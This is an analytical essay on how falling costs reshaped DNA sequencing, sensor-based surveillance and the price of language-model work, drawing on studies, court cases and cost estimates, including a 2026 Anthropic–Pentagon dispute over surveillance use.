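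Green judged the methods by the cost of a finished reference with less than one error in 10,000 bases, whereas Weber and Myers thought most researchers would rather have usable sequence early and leave the difficult regions for later. Relative prices then moved in favour of the shotgun method. Istrail and colleagues noted that finishing was getting more expensive relative to raw reading, so it made sense to buy more reads. Green's calculation had depended on three extra readings of the genome being a serious expense.

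### From chosen genes to the whole genome

People's genomes differ at millions of positions, and some of these variants affect the risk of disease. When testing each variant was expensive, researchers usually picked a few genes that seemed biologically plausible. For depression, an obvious candidate was the gene for a protein that transports serotonin, because common antidepressants act on that protein. Caspi and colleagues (2003) studied 847 young adults and reported that stressful events led to depression more often in people with a particular version of this gene. Hundreds of studies of candidate genes for depression followed.

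*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression* (Border and colleagues, 2019) tested the 18 most studied candidate genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. It found no clear evidence that the commonly studied variants of these genes affected depression, either alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood abuse. As a group, the candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. The researchers registered their analyses in advance and showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result.

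The alternative is to test variants across the whole genome without guessing which ones matter, but this requires much stricter evidence. If researchers tested a million variants unrelated to the trait at the usual 5% threshold, they would expect 50,000 false positives. They therefore divide the threshold by a million, to 5 in 100 million. Small effects meet that threshold only in very large samples, so the number of participants became the main constraint. Howard and colleagues (2019) combined data on about 807,000 people and found 102 variants associated with depression, each with a tiny effect.

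Genotyping chips, not cheap sequencing, made the early scans possible. The chips check only several hundred thousand chosen positions in the genome. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so one position can stand in for many others. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium used chips to compare about 14,000 patients with seven diseases against 3,000 other people. Sequencing all 17,000 genomes would have cost about $150 billion at NHGRI's figure for that July.

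Sequencing did help show which positions a chip should check. Weber and Myers had considered this a main advantage of their plan, since fragments from several donors would reveal where people differ. Green replied that finishing one reference and comparing other people's fragments with it would be cheaper, and that overlapping pieces from different donors would reveal some variants at no extra cost. The International SNP Map Working Group (2001) found most of its 1.42 million variants in essentially these two ways.

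### Reading DNA in order to count it

The new machines of 2008 produced very short reads, which made genomes harder to assemble. But once a reference genome exists, a read of about 30 bases is often enough to identify where a fragment came from. A laboratory can then count the fragments from each place. Barbara Wold and Richard Myers (not the Myers in the shotgun dispute) called such techniques "sequence census" methods in a 2008 article.

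Cells copy active genes into a related molecule, RNA. To measure gene activity, a laboratory converts the RNA into DNA, reads millions of fragments and counts how many match each gene. A common measure divides this count by the gene's length in thousands of bases, because long genes produce more fragments, and by the total number of fragments read, in millions. A gene 2,000 bases long that matches 600 of 20 million fragments scores 600/(2 × 20), or 15.

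The same machine can show where a protein attaches to DNA. Researchers fix the protein in place, break up the DNA and use an antibody to pull out the fragments that carry the protein. When they sequence these fragments, the reads pile up where the protein was attached. Johnson and colleagues (2007) used this method to locate 1,946 binding sites of one protein.

Researchers can find a virus from reads that match its genome, or from the reads left over after a computer removes the human ones. Feng and colleagues (2008) used the second method to discover a new virus in a rare skin cancer.

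Shendure and Lieberman Aiden observed in *The Expanding Scope of DNA Sequencing* (2012) that inventors of new applications kept recombining existing laboratory techniques. Much of the novelty was in finding ways to turn other biological questions into collections of DNA fragments that a sequencer could read.

Prenatal testing became one of the most widely used applications of cheap sequencing. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the pregnancy. Suppose they make up 10% of the DNA fragments in her blood. If the fetus has Down's syndrome, it has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, so the sample contains 5% more fragments from that chromosome than usual. Chromosome 21 normally supplies about 1.3% of sequenced fragments, or 65,000 out of 5 million, and the extra chromosome adds 3,250. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, here about 255, so the excess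 stands out. With only 50,000 sequenced fragments, the expected count would be 650, and an excess of about 33 could easily be chance.

Fan and colleagues (2008) sequenced an average of about 5 million reads for each of 18 pregnancies and correctly identified all 12 in which the fetus had an extra chromosome. Based on NHGRI's figures for October 2007, 5 million reads would have cost about $1.1 million on the older machines. A year later, 5 million reads of 30 bases would have cost about $570, and by January 2012 about $14. The cost fell so steeply because the test counts reads, which need only 30 bases each, and the new machines removed the need to pay for 500.

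Companies began selling prenatal sequencing tests for Down's syndrome in 2011. Bianchi and colleagues (2014) compared sequencing with standard screening in about 1,900 women, and found that the rate of false alarms for Down's syndrome was 0.3% with sequencing and 3.6% with standard screening. Women still need a more invasive test to confirm a positive result, but far fewer women with healthy pregnancies now have one.

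### A cheap genome and its analysis

In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis published a commentary titled *The $1,000 Genome, the $100,000 Analysis?* The analysis involves working out which of the four to five million differences between a typical person's genome and the reference help explain a patient's illness. This takes specialists with knowledge of genetics, computing and the disease itself. The $100,000 was a provocation rather than a measured cost, but if it were right, free sequencing would cut the total by only about 1%.

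NHGRI's curve covers initial data processing but not assembling the reads, finding variants or interpreting them. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that the $1,000 genome is "really the $1000 alignment", because it relies on an existing reference genome. Computing also became a larger share of the total cost for a time, since sequencing costs fell about 200 times as far as computing costs between late 2007 and early 2012. The problem has persisted as sequencing prices have fallen further. Front Line Genomics, discussing an $80 genome, warns that labour, data management and analysis do not necessarily get cheaper when sequencing does.

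Interpretation is thus a complement of sequencing, but some uses need much less of it than others. A prenatal test only has to detect whether there are too many fragments from a particular chromosome, and software can do this the same way for every patient. A doctor looking for the cause of an unexplained illness starts with millions of genetic differences and may end with several whose effects nobody knows. The fall in price therefore helped prenatal screening more than diagnosis from a whole genome.

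### What the institute foresaw in 2003

When the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, Francis Collins, then NHGRI's director, and three colleagues published *A Vision for the Future of Genomics Research*. It included a wish list of technologies that seemed almost out of reach:

- sequencing a human genome for $1,000 or less
- testing 2,000 people at 400,000 positions each for $10,000 or less
- making DNA to order for a cent per base
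- measuring a chemical marking called methylation on all the DNA in a single cell
- monitoring every protein in a single cell

A second human genome would have cost about $50 million at the time, so the first wish, a $1,000 genome, required a 50,000-fold fall in cost. NHGRI's cost figures first fell below $1,000 in November 2019. The institute had funded research aimed at that price, so reaching it is as much evidence of the value of a funded target as of foresight.

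The second wish worked out to $5 a person. Chips still cost hundreds of dollars a person in 2007, yet the Wellcome Trust consortium scanned more than eight times as many people as Collins and colleagues had described. They had correctly identified a practice that would spread, but it became worthwhile at a much higher price than they named.

They were less successful with medicine. The vision called for using genomes to predict disease and people's responses to drugs. Eight years later Green and Guyer (2011), also of NHGRI, wrote that profound improvements in the effectiveness of healthcare were still many years away. Genome-wide scans had found many variants by then, but most had effects too small to help much in predicting one person's risk of a common disease.

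The wish list doesn't include counting, even though laboratories were already doing it. In 1995 Velculescu and colleagues measured gene activity by sequencing short tags from RNA and counting them. Like Simon's card-shuffling test in statistics, the method worked but was laborious, and chips that measured gene activity without sequencing were a popular alternative. A forecaster in 2003 could have predicted routine counts of gene activity by asking what Velculescu's method would be good for if reads cost thousands of times less. The same question probably wouldn't have led them to a blood test for Down's syndrome, which also depended on the 1997 discovery of fetal DNA in the mother's blood.

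## What became worth doing when sensors got cheap?

A sensor turns something physical, such as light, movement or position, into a signal a machine can record. From the 1990s, sensors became cheap enough to put in cars, phones and street cameras. As with DNA sequencing, people could soon collect far more data than they could interpret.

### A forecast from 1997

In *Sensors* (1997), the forecaster Paul Saffo argued that about once a decade a newly cheap component reshapes information technology. Cheap microprocessors brought the personal computer in the 1980s. In the 1990s cheap lasers brought compact discs and optical fibre, which made the World Wide Web practical. Saffo expected sensors to shape the next decade.

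None of these components was new when its decade began. Microprocessors and communications lasers had been in laboratories for years, and in Saffo's account they began to matter once they were cheap enough for ordinary products. Sensors seemed to be reaching that point in 1997. Chipmakers could build an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, for a couple of dollars. The price of GPS systems had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to under $500, and a video camera for a computer cost manufacturers about $9.

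Saffo used the car to show how one consequence leads to another. Everyone expected the horseless carriage, because inventors were trying to build it. Cars then caused traffic jams, a second-order effect, because drivers slow one another down. Drivers moved to suburbs, and the suburbs grew into huge urban regions, although people in 1900 had expected cars to disperse the population.

The essay was part of a ten-year forecast but put dates on few of its predictions, so the table judges them at two points.

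| Forecast | By 2007 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air bags that detect a passenger's presence and size | Yes | Yes |
| Air bags too cheap to be worth stealing | No | No |
| Single-chip video cameras for far less than $9 | Yes | Yes |
| Sensors in parcels to track valuable cargo | Partly | Yes |
| Disposable video cameras as a consumer fad | Briefly on sale | Gone |
| Cameras everywhere, watched mainly by machines | No | Largely |
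| Autonomous flying machines used as weapons | No | Partly |
| Structures that sense loads and adjust to them, saving material | No | Rarely |
| Analogue electronics as the exciting frontier, with digital seeming dull | No | No |

The two clear successes by 2007 needed little except the cheap component. Cameras monitored by machines also needed software that could recognise what was in a picture, which became reliable only in the 2010s. The mistake about air bags was to treat the price of one part as the price of the whole. Accelerometers became very cheap, but a replacement air bag still cost around $1,000, so thieves kept stealing air bags.

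Saffo's examples also left out the mobile phone, which is how most people came to own an accelerometer, a camera and a GPS receiver. The idea that one component shapes each decade was already weak, because it rested on two past cases chosen with hindsight. Storage, batteries and radio chips were improving in the same years, and the phone needed all of them.

### The price of following someone

The clearest figures on what cheap sensors changed come from police work. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what it costs US federal agents to track one person. An agent's time costs about $50 an hour. Following someone secretly takes about five agents, so one can always take over when the target turns a corner. Following a beeper, an older radio device, takes two agents in a car.

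| Method | Cost per hour over 1 day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Times cheaper than five cars over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | 5.5 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | 1.1 |
| One car, two agents | $105 | $105 | 2.6 |
| Five cars, one agent each | $275 | $275 | 1 |
| Beeper | $113 | $105 | 2.6 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | 770 |
| Phone location (T-Mobile) | $4.17 | $4.17 | 66 |
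| Phone location (AT&T) | $5.21 | $1.19 | 231 |
| Phone location (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 | 6,160 |

Using the GPS device costs $240 whether agents track a car for a day or for four weeks. The total includes $200 to pay two agents to fit and remove the device and $40 for the monthly service fee. Once the device is on the car, another day of tracking within those four weeks costs nothing extra, so agents have little reason to stop.

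Cheap tracking also let agents follow far more people. In 2012 the FBI had 3,000 GPS devices in use. Following 3,000 people by car would take 15,000 agents on duty at all times, more than the 13,785 agents in the whole bureau. If agents worked 50-hour weeks, the FBI would need about 50,000 to cover every shift.

The figures cover only the cost of acquiring locations, not equipment or the time it takes to review the data. A GPS device also records less than a team of agents, who can see whom the target meets.

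Bankston and Soltani asked what such a fall in cost should mean for the law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices called this a search, and five thought that monitoring for that long invaded privacy in itself. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following a car for four weeks took so many people that police would do it only in unusually important cases.

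On this view, the high cost of surveillance had protected people much as a legal right would. The legal scholar Harry Surden called such protections structural rights, and another scholar, Orin Kerr, argued that courts restore the balance between police and suspects when technology upsets it. Bankston and Soltani combined the two ideas into a rule of thumb: if a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment should limit its use.

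The rule fits the Court's earlier decisions. In the 1980s the justices let police follow beepers on public roads, a method that cost a little over a third as much as using five cars. Over 28 days, a GPS device costs about 1/295 as much as a beeper. But Bankston and Soltani admitted that the tenfold threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and it has odd results. On their figures, a GPS device becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours, so the rule would not cover an afternoon's tracking. A technique could also become 25 times cheaper in two fivefold steps without breaking the rule at either step.

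The Supreme Court has moved in the same direction, though without adopting a numerical test. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required the government to get a warrant before making phone companies hand over seven days of location records. It did so partly because phone tracking was, in Chief Justice John Roberts's words, "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient". According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026.

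### Recording a whole country

Recording everybody takes far more storage than tracking one suspect. In *Recording Everything*, Villasenor (2011) predicted that authoritarian governments would soon be able to store nearly everything people said or did within their borders. The price of hard-disk storage had fallen from about $85,000 per gigabyte in 1984 to five cents in 2011, or tenfold roughly every four years.

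A person who spends an hour a day on the phone produces about 3.3 gigabytes of audio a year. Storing that on disk cost 17 cents in 2011, so storing a year of calls by Syria's 15 million people over 14 would have cost $2.5 million. Villasenor also considered the Chinese city of Chongqing, which was installing up to 500,000 street cameras. Both forecasts assumed that storage prices would keep falling at the same rate.

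Prices fell much more slowly. By 2020 Backblaze, a storage company that publishes what it pays for disks, was paying about two cents per gigabyte.

| One year of recordings | Cost in 2011 | Forecast for 2020 | Cost at two cents per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls in Syria | $2.5 million | $25,000 | $1 million |
| Video from Chongqing's cameras | $300 million | $3 million | $120 million |

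The forecast prices were therefore too low by a factor of about 40. This hardly mattered for phone calls, because most governments could already afford $2.5 million, but it mattered a great deal for high-quality video, because $120 million a year is a serious expense even for a large city.

One government was already recording a whole country's calls when Villasenor wrote. In 2014 Barton Gellman and Soltani reported in the *Washington Post*, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built a system to record every phone call in a foreign country. The system reached full capacity in 2011 and kept the calls for 30 days. Villasenor had predicted a "surveillance time machine" that would let governments listen to calls people made before they came under suspicion, and an NSA manager also compared the agency's system to a time machine.

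The prediction was right about what governments would want, but it focused on authoritarian ones. The NSA and many of the police forces that now track vehicles belong to democracies. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month and feed a searchable national database. Permanent archives of video have been slower to appear. China's counter-terrorism law, for example, requires likely targets of terrorism to keep their footage for at least 90 days.

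Villasenor noted that governments would have to organise and search the recordings as well as store them. He expected them to borrow tools that companies were developing for their own data. NSA analysts were listening to less than 1% of the calls the agency stored.

### Fifty billion devices

Forecasters who expected cheap sensors on almost everything made a different mistake. In 2010 Hans Vestberg, then chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson, predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Dave Evans of Cisco, which makes network equipment, gave the same figure in 2011. Evans estimated that 12.5 billion devices were connected in 2010, so the forecast required the number to double every five years.

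These totals included phones and computers as well as the sensors, meters and machines known as the internet of things. The research firm IoT Analytics put the number of active connected devices at 21.7 billion in 2020, including 11.7 billion in the internet of things. The forecast was more than twice the actual total. Both forecasters had lowered their forecasts by 2016, when Amy Nordrum reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that Evans expected 30 billion devices by 2020 and Ericsson expected 28 billion by 2021.

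Counting rules explain part of the gap. IoT Analytics left out simple tags that only transmit an identity, and it counted many sensors sharing one connection as a single connection. A phone with ten sensors also counts as one device. The world had about six billion smartphone subscriptions in 2020, so at ten sensors per phone, phones alone would have contained about 60 billion sensors.

Sensors spread fastest in products that already had a battery, a network connection and an owner who kept them charged. A sensor on a pump or a bridge needs its own power, connection and upkeep, and somebody has to install it. Goldman Sachs estimated that the average price of a sensor fell from $1.30 in 2004 to 60 cents in 2014. If connecting a pump costs $200 in labour and equipment, the 70-cent saving cuts the total by about a third of 1%. Similarly, in Bankston and Soltani's GPS tracking example, a free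 device would still cost $240 to fit, run and remove.

Companies also needed to do something useful with the readings. In a 2017 survey of 1,845 business and technology managers, Cisco found that 60% of internet-of-things projects stalled at the trial stage. Managers blamed limited expertise, poor data and difficulty getting teams to work together, among other things. Cheaper sensors would not have solved any of these problems. When the forecasters predicted how many things could be connected, they did not work out how many were worth connecting.

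### Three million pictures of the Serengeti

Even people who installed sensors often ignored the data. In 2015 the consultancy McKinsey described an oil rig with 30,000 sensors, where workers examined only 1% of the readings. Wildlife research shows what can happen when the data also becomes easy to examine.

Ecologists can count animals without waiting for them by using camera traps, which take pictures when something moves in front of them. The Snapshot Serengeti project placed 225 of them in a Tanzanian national park, and in about three years the cameras took 1.2 million short bursts of pictures. Roughly three-quarters of the bursts contained no animal, because moving grass and heat can also set off a camera. The project recruited about 68,000 volunteers, who made 10.8 million classifications, or nine per burst.

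Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on 3.2 million of these images to recognise 48 kinds of animal. The software could label 99.3% of the data with 96.6% accuracy, the same as teams of volunteers, when it set aside the images with the least certain predictions. They estimated that this would save more than 17,000 hours of human work, or over eight years for one person working full time.

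Few wildlife projects can attract 68,000 volunteers, so without software many would leave their pictures unexamined. Tabak and colleagues (2019) trained a similar system on images from the United States and ran it on a laptop at about 2,000 images a minute. At that speed, 3.2 million images would take about 27 hours. The system was 98% accurate on American images but only 82% accurate on images from Canada, so a project in a new place still has to pay someone to check a sample and perhaps retrain the software.

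The software's labels need more checking when a species is rare, but the software may also help most with rare species. Suppose a species appears in one image in 10,000, and the software finds every real case but also wrongly reports the species in one image in 1,000. Among 3.2 million images, it would flag 320 real sightings and about 3,200 false ones, so about ten in eleven of its reports would be false. But an ecologist could check the roughly 3,520 flagged images in a few days, whereas searching all 3.2 million might never be worth the time.

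### Who may analyse everyone's data?

Phones and apps also record people, and companies sell the resulting data. US government agencies buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and purchases. They argue that they don't need a warrant to buy these records, because *Carpenter* requires one only when the government compels a company to hand records over. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

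In early 2026 these purchases became part of a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's contract prohibited the military from using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

In Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but argued that some domestic mass surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can already buy scattered records that reveal little individually, and powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale."

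The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Department's AI work, told Pirate Wires (2026) that domestic surveillance was not the Department's business and that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet. He also objected to asking a supplier for exceptions, since nobody could foresee every case in a department of three million people.

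Parnell and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Parnell ruled out surveillance that is already illegal, while Amodei worried about analysing data that the government can legally buy. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Michael had pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law.

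The Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and in May it announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. The Department had relied on two legal powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A judge in San Francisco found its use of one unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld its use of the other in September. In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Those rulings concern the Department's power to exclude a supplier and do not settle what it may do with purchased data.

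Intelligence agencies combined such data before language models existed. As Just Security explains, earlier software mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories. Language models can read unsorted text, infer a writer's politics and sometimes identify an anonymous author from style and content. An analyst can use one to start with an opinion and search for everyone who seems to hold it.

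During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the rate of pay Bankston and Soltani used, employing that many agents would cost nearly $200 million a year. Software could not replace the agents who infiltrated the groups, but it could do much of the reading and filing. Amodei's argument resembles Alito's in *Jones*, except that the practical protection that is disappearing is the limit on analysts' time. Bankston and Soltani left data mining for later work, but a tenfold fall in the cost of analysis would raise the same question as a tenfold fall in the cost of tracking.

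Mistakes also affect this practice differently from reading contracts or labelling wildlife. A system that screens 100 million people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 produces 100,000 false alarms. A firm that wrongly flags its own contracts has to pay a lawyer to check them, but a security agency can put people on a watchlist or search them at the border without checking first. Much of the harm then falls on the people it flags. The agency's analysts may also fear blame for a missed threat more than for a false alarm. The practice can therefore seem worthwhile to the agency even when it does more harm than good overall.

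## How cheap has machine cognitive labour become?

AI companies charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. The price per token is a poor guide to what a job will cost, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Denain, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Although each token cost about three times as much, the whole job cost only a third as much.

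A forecaster needs to track the fixed-capability price, which is the cost of getting the same level of performance over time. The frontier price is the cost of using the most capable systems on the hardest tasks they can do, and it can rise while the fixed-capability price falls. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes two ways to test a model that match these two prices. An evaluator can choose a score and find the least spending that reaches it, or keep spending until more money barely improves the score and report the result. A fixed-capability price exists only once some model can reach the chosen score.

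### What companies charge per token

OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020. By February 2025, Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents this 600-fold fall. It also reports list prices for 318 models, collected on 28 March 2026, which ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens.

Du sorted 62 notable prices since 2020 into three tiers and fitted a trend to each.

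| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Time for the price to halve | Share of price variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | No clear trend | 3% |

Even the economy price fell by about 47% a year, much more slowly than the fixed-capability estimates below. One reason is that Du defined the tiers by price. When a company cuts a model's price from $6 to $4, the model leaves the flagship tier, and the average price of the remaining flagships may not fall. Buyers who need only a certain level of performance can switch to a cheaper tier once its models are good enough, and Du's trends don't include that saving.

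Flagship prices stayed high partly because of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du takes the gap as proof that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. R1's price shows that a company could sell reasoning cheaply, but it doesn't show what o1 cost to run, because R1 was a different model.

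More recent list prices show the same split. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz tracked the output prices of flagship models up to July 2026 and found that most were increasing. The price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. At the end of July, however, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

### The same performance for less

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of a given level of performance fell on six benchmarks. It took the score of a well-known model, found the cheapest model at each later date that scored at least as well, and fitted a trend to the token prices. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small model, scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's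 score fell 40-fold each year.

Across all the benchmarks and scores, estimates of the fall in price ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The lowest estimate comes from a coding test over 18 months, and the highest from only four models that appeared within seven months. In those seven months, the price of matching GPT-4o on the science questions fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, which works out to 900-fold over a full year at the same pace. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

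Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running an entire benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them, then estimated how that cost changed between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Price observations |
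|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| Fixing real software faults | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

They summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold annual fall. The software estimate is very weak because its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. Newer models often use more tokens, which a price per token doesn't reflect. Their data also starts in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and covers nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. In 2026 Epoch AI accepted much of this criticism of its earlier series, added that developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks, and estimated that prices were falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

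Token counts cannot explain the whole difference. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* also compared scores with the actual cost of running each model, and its title implies that costs fall 64-fold each year. On one set of unusual programming tasks, matching GPT-4's June 2023 score cost about $0.60 at the time and later $0.0014. The estimated rate of decline evidently depends heavily on the choice of test and period.

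The newest estimate, made by Epoch AI in September 2026, falls between these, at a 13-fold drop a year. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe that figure as an average over reasoning, mathematics and science tests since 2023. For long-range projections, they prefer a fall of at least fourfold a year in the underlying cost of computing, because prices also fall when competition cuts profit margins, which can shrink only so far.

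Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so providers compete hard and have little profit margin left to cut. The cost of matching a given benchmark score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for roughly 1.4-fold of that, which leaves about threefold for better algorithms and training.

Averages also hide how much the fall in cost varies with the level of performance. On the science questions, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A practice may therefore get cheaper much faster if it needs an ability that models gained recently than if an old, weak model could already handle it.

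### Is the frontier getting more expensive?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any given benchmark score fell. Both can happen at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a record score takes a hundred times as many, the record costs ten times more. Their estimate is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

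In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the cost of running AI agents compares with human wages. He used METR's measure of a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours a person would take. If a model can do half of all two-hour tasks and costs $20 to run on one, its hourly cost is $10.

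Ord read the hourly costs of AI models off a METR chart showing how each model's time horizon grew with spending. Each model's hourly cost was lowest at a certain task length and rose for longer tasks. At its lowest, the cost was $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near the models' limits, it reached $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 on tasks of an hour and a half. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour.

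Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest point and near their limits. Since time horizons grow with each generation, Ord inferred that hourly costs were probably rising too. If so, what people could afford to use models for would fall further and further behind METR's trend. Ord called this moderate evidence. He had few models and did not plot hourly cost against release date, and METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from the price of o1, an older and expensive model.

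A 2026 reanalysis of METR's records of individual attempts reached the opposite conclusion. For tasks that each model completed near its own time horizon, it compared the model's cost with what a person would have cost. The model's cost was typically about 3% of the person's, and this ratio did not rise from one generation to the next.

The two methods give different results because METR's chart shows a spending limit, which is often much more than a model spends on a typical task. Suppose a model does ordinary two-hour tasks for $2 each but needs up to $40 for each of the few eight-hour tasks it completes. Those rare successes raise its estimated time horizon, so the estimate may reach two hours only with a limit of $40. Ord's method then gives $20 an hour, although a typical two-hour task costs $1 an hour. For GPT-5, successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29,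 whereas Ord's method required a budget of more than $10.

The 3% figure has its own bias, because it counts only successes and models probably succeed more often on cheap tasks. Including failures raised the typical cost for OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed it little for most others. In a test closer to Ord's worry, the reanalysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay. Time horizons still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cost limit.

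Replying for Epoch AI, Denain points out that Ord compared models that were the best available when they came out, so the comparison does not show how cheap the same abilities became afterwards. Denain accepts that using a new ability can be expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive.

Ord's claim that hourly costs are rising towards human wages does not hold for METR's software tasks, and neither does the $350 figure. But he is right to warn more generally that showing a model can do something doesn't show that anyone can afford it. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at high effort on one set of reasoning puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues' finding is also compatible with the reanalysis, because a new model may cost more than its predecessor on the same test and still be able to do longer tasks, which would cost more to give to a person. Outside software, there is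 little evidence about how frontier costs compare with wages.

### A $50,000 task

Denain imagines that the first AI able to perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so at a cost of $50,000. The table shows what happens to that price if it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

| Time from now | Price if it falls 5-fold a year | Price if it falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
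| Today | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One year | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Two years | $2,000 | $500 |
| Three years | $400 | $50 |

After three years, one price is eight times the other, but the date when the task becomes affordable is much less uncertain. A firm willing to pay $1,000 would wait 2.4 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one. At the fourfold and 13-fold rates above, it would wait 2.8 and 1.5 years.

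These dates assume that the trend continues and applies to the task. Denain gives reasons for caution about both. Much of the fall in price comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and there may be a size below which a model cannot do complicated work, however well it imitates. These small models also seem more brittle, and may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. A firm that needs reliable work might therefore need a more expensive model than the benchmark price suggests, and have to wait longer for its price to fall.

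### What the token price leaves out

An AI agent searches, uses tools and checks its own work, so a single task can require dozens of model calls, as O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* points out. A firm can account for these calls by measuring the price per task, but that price omits the cost of preparing the task, checking the output and correcting errors.

A hypothetical two-hour software task shows how much these costs matter. An engineer who charges $120 an hour would do it for $240. A model attempts it for 3% of that, or $7.20, and succeeds half the time. The engineer spends 15 minutes describing the task and 30 minutes checking the result, then does the work by hand if the model failed.

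| Item | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Describing the task | $30.00 |
| The model's attempt | $7.20 |
| Checking the result | $60.00 |
| Redoing the half that fail | $120.00 |
| Total | $217.20 |

The model costs 97% less than the engineer, but using it saves the firm less than 10%. Making the model free would save only another $7.20 per task. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80% would save $72 per task, because the engineer would redo fewer tasks.

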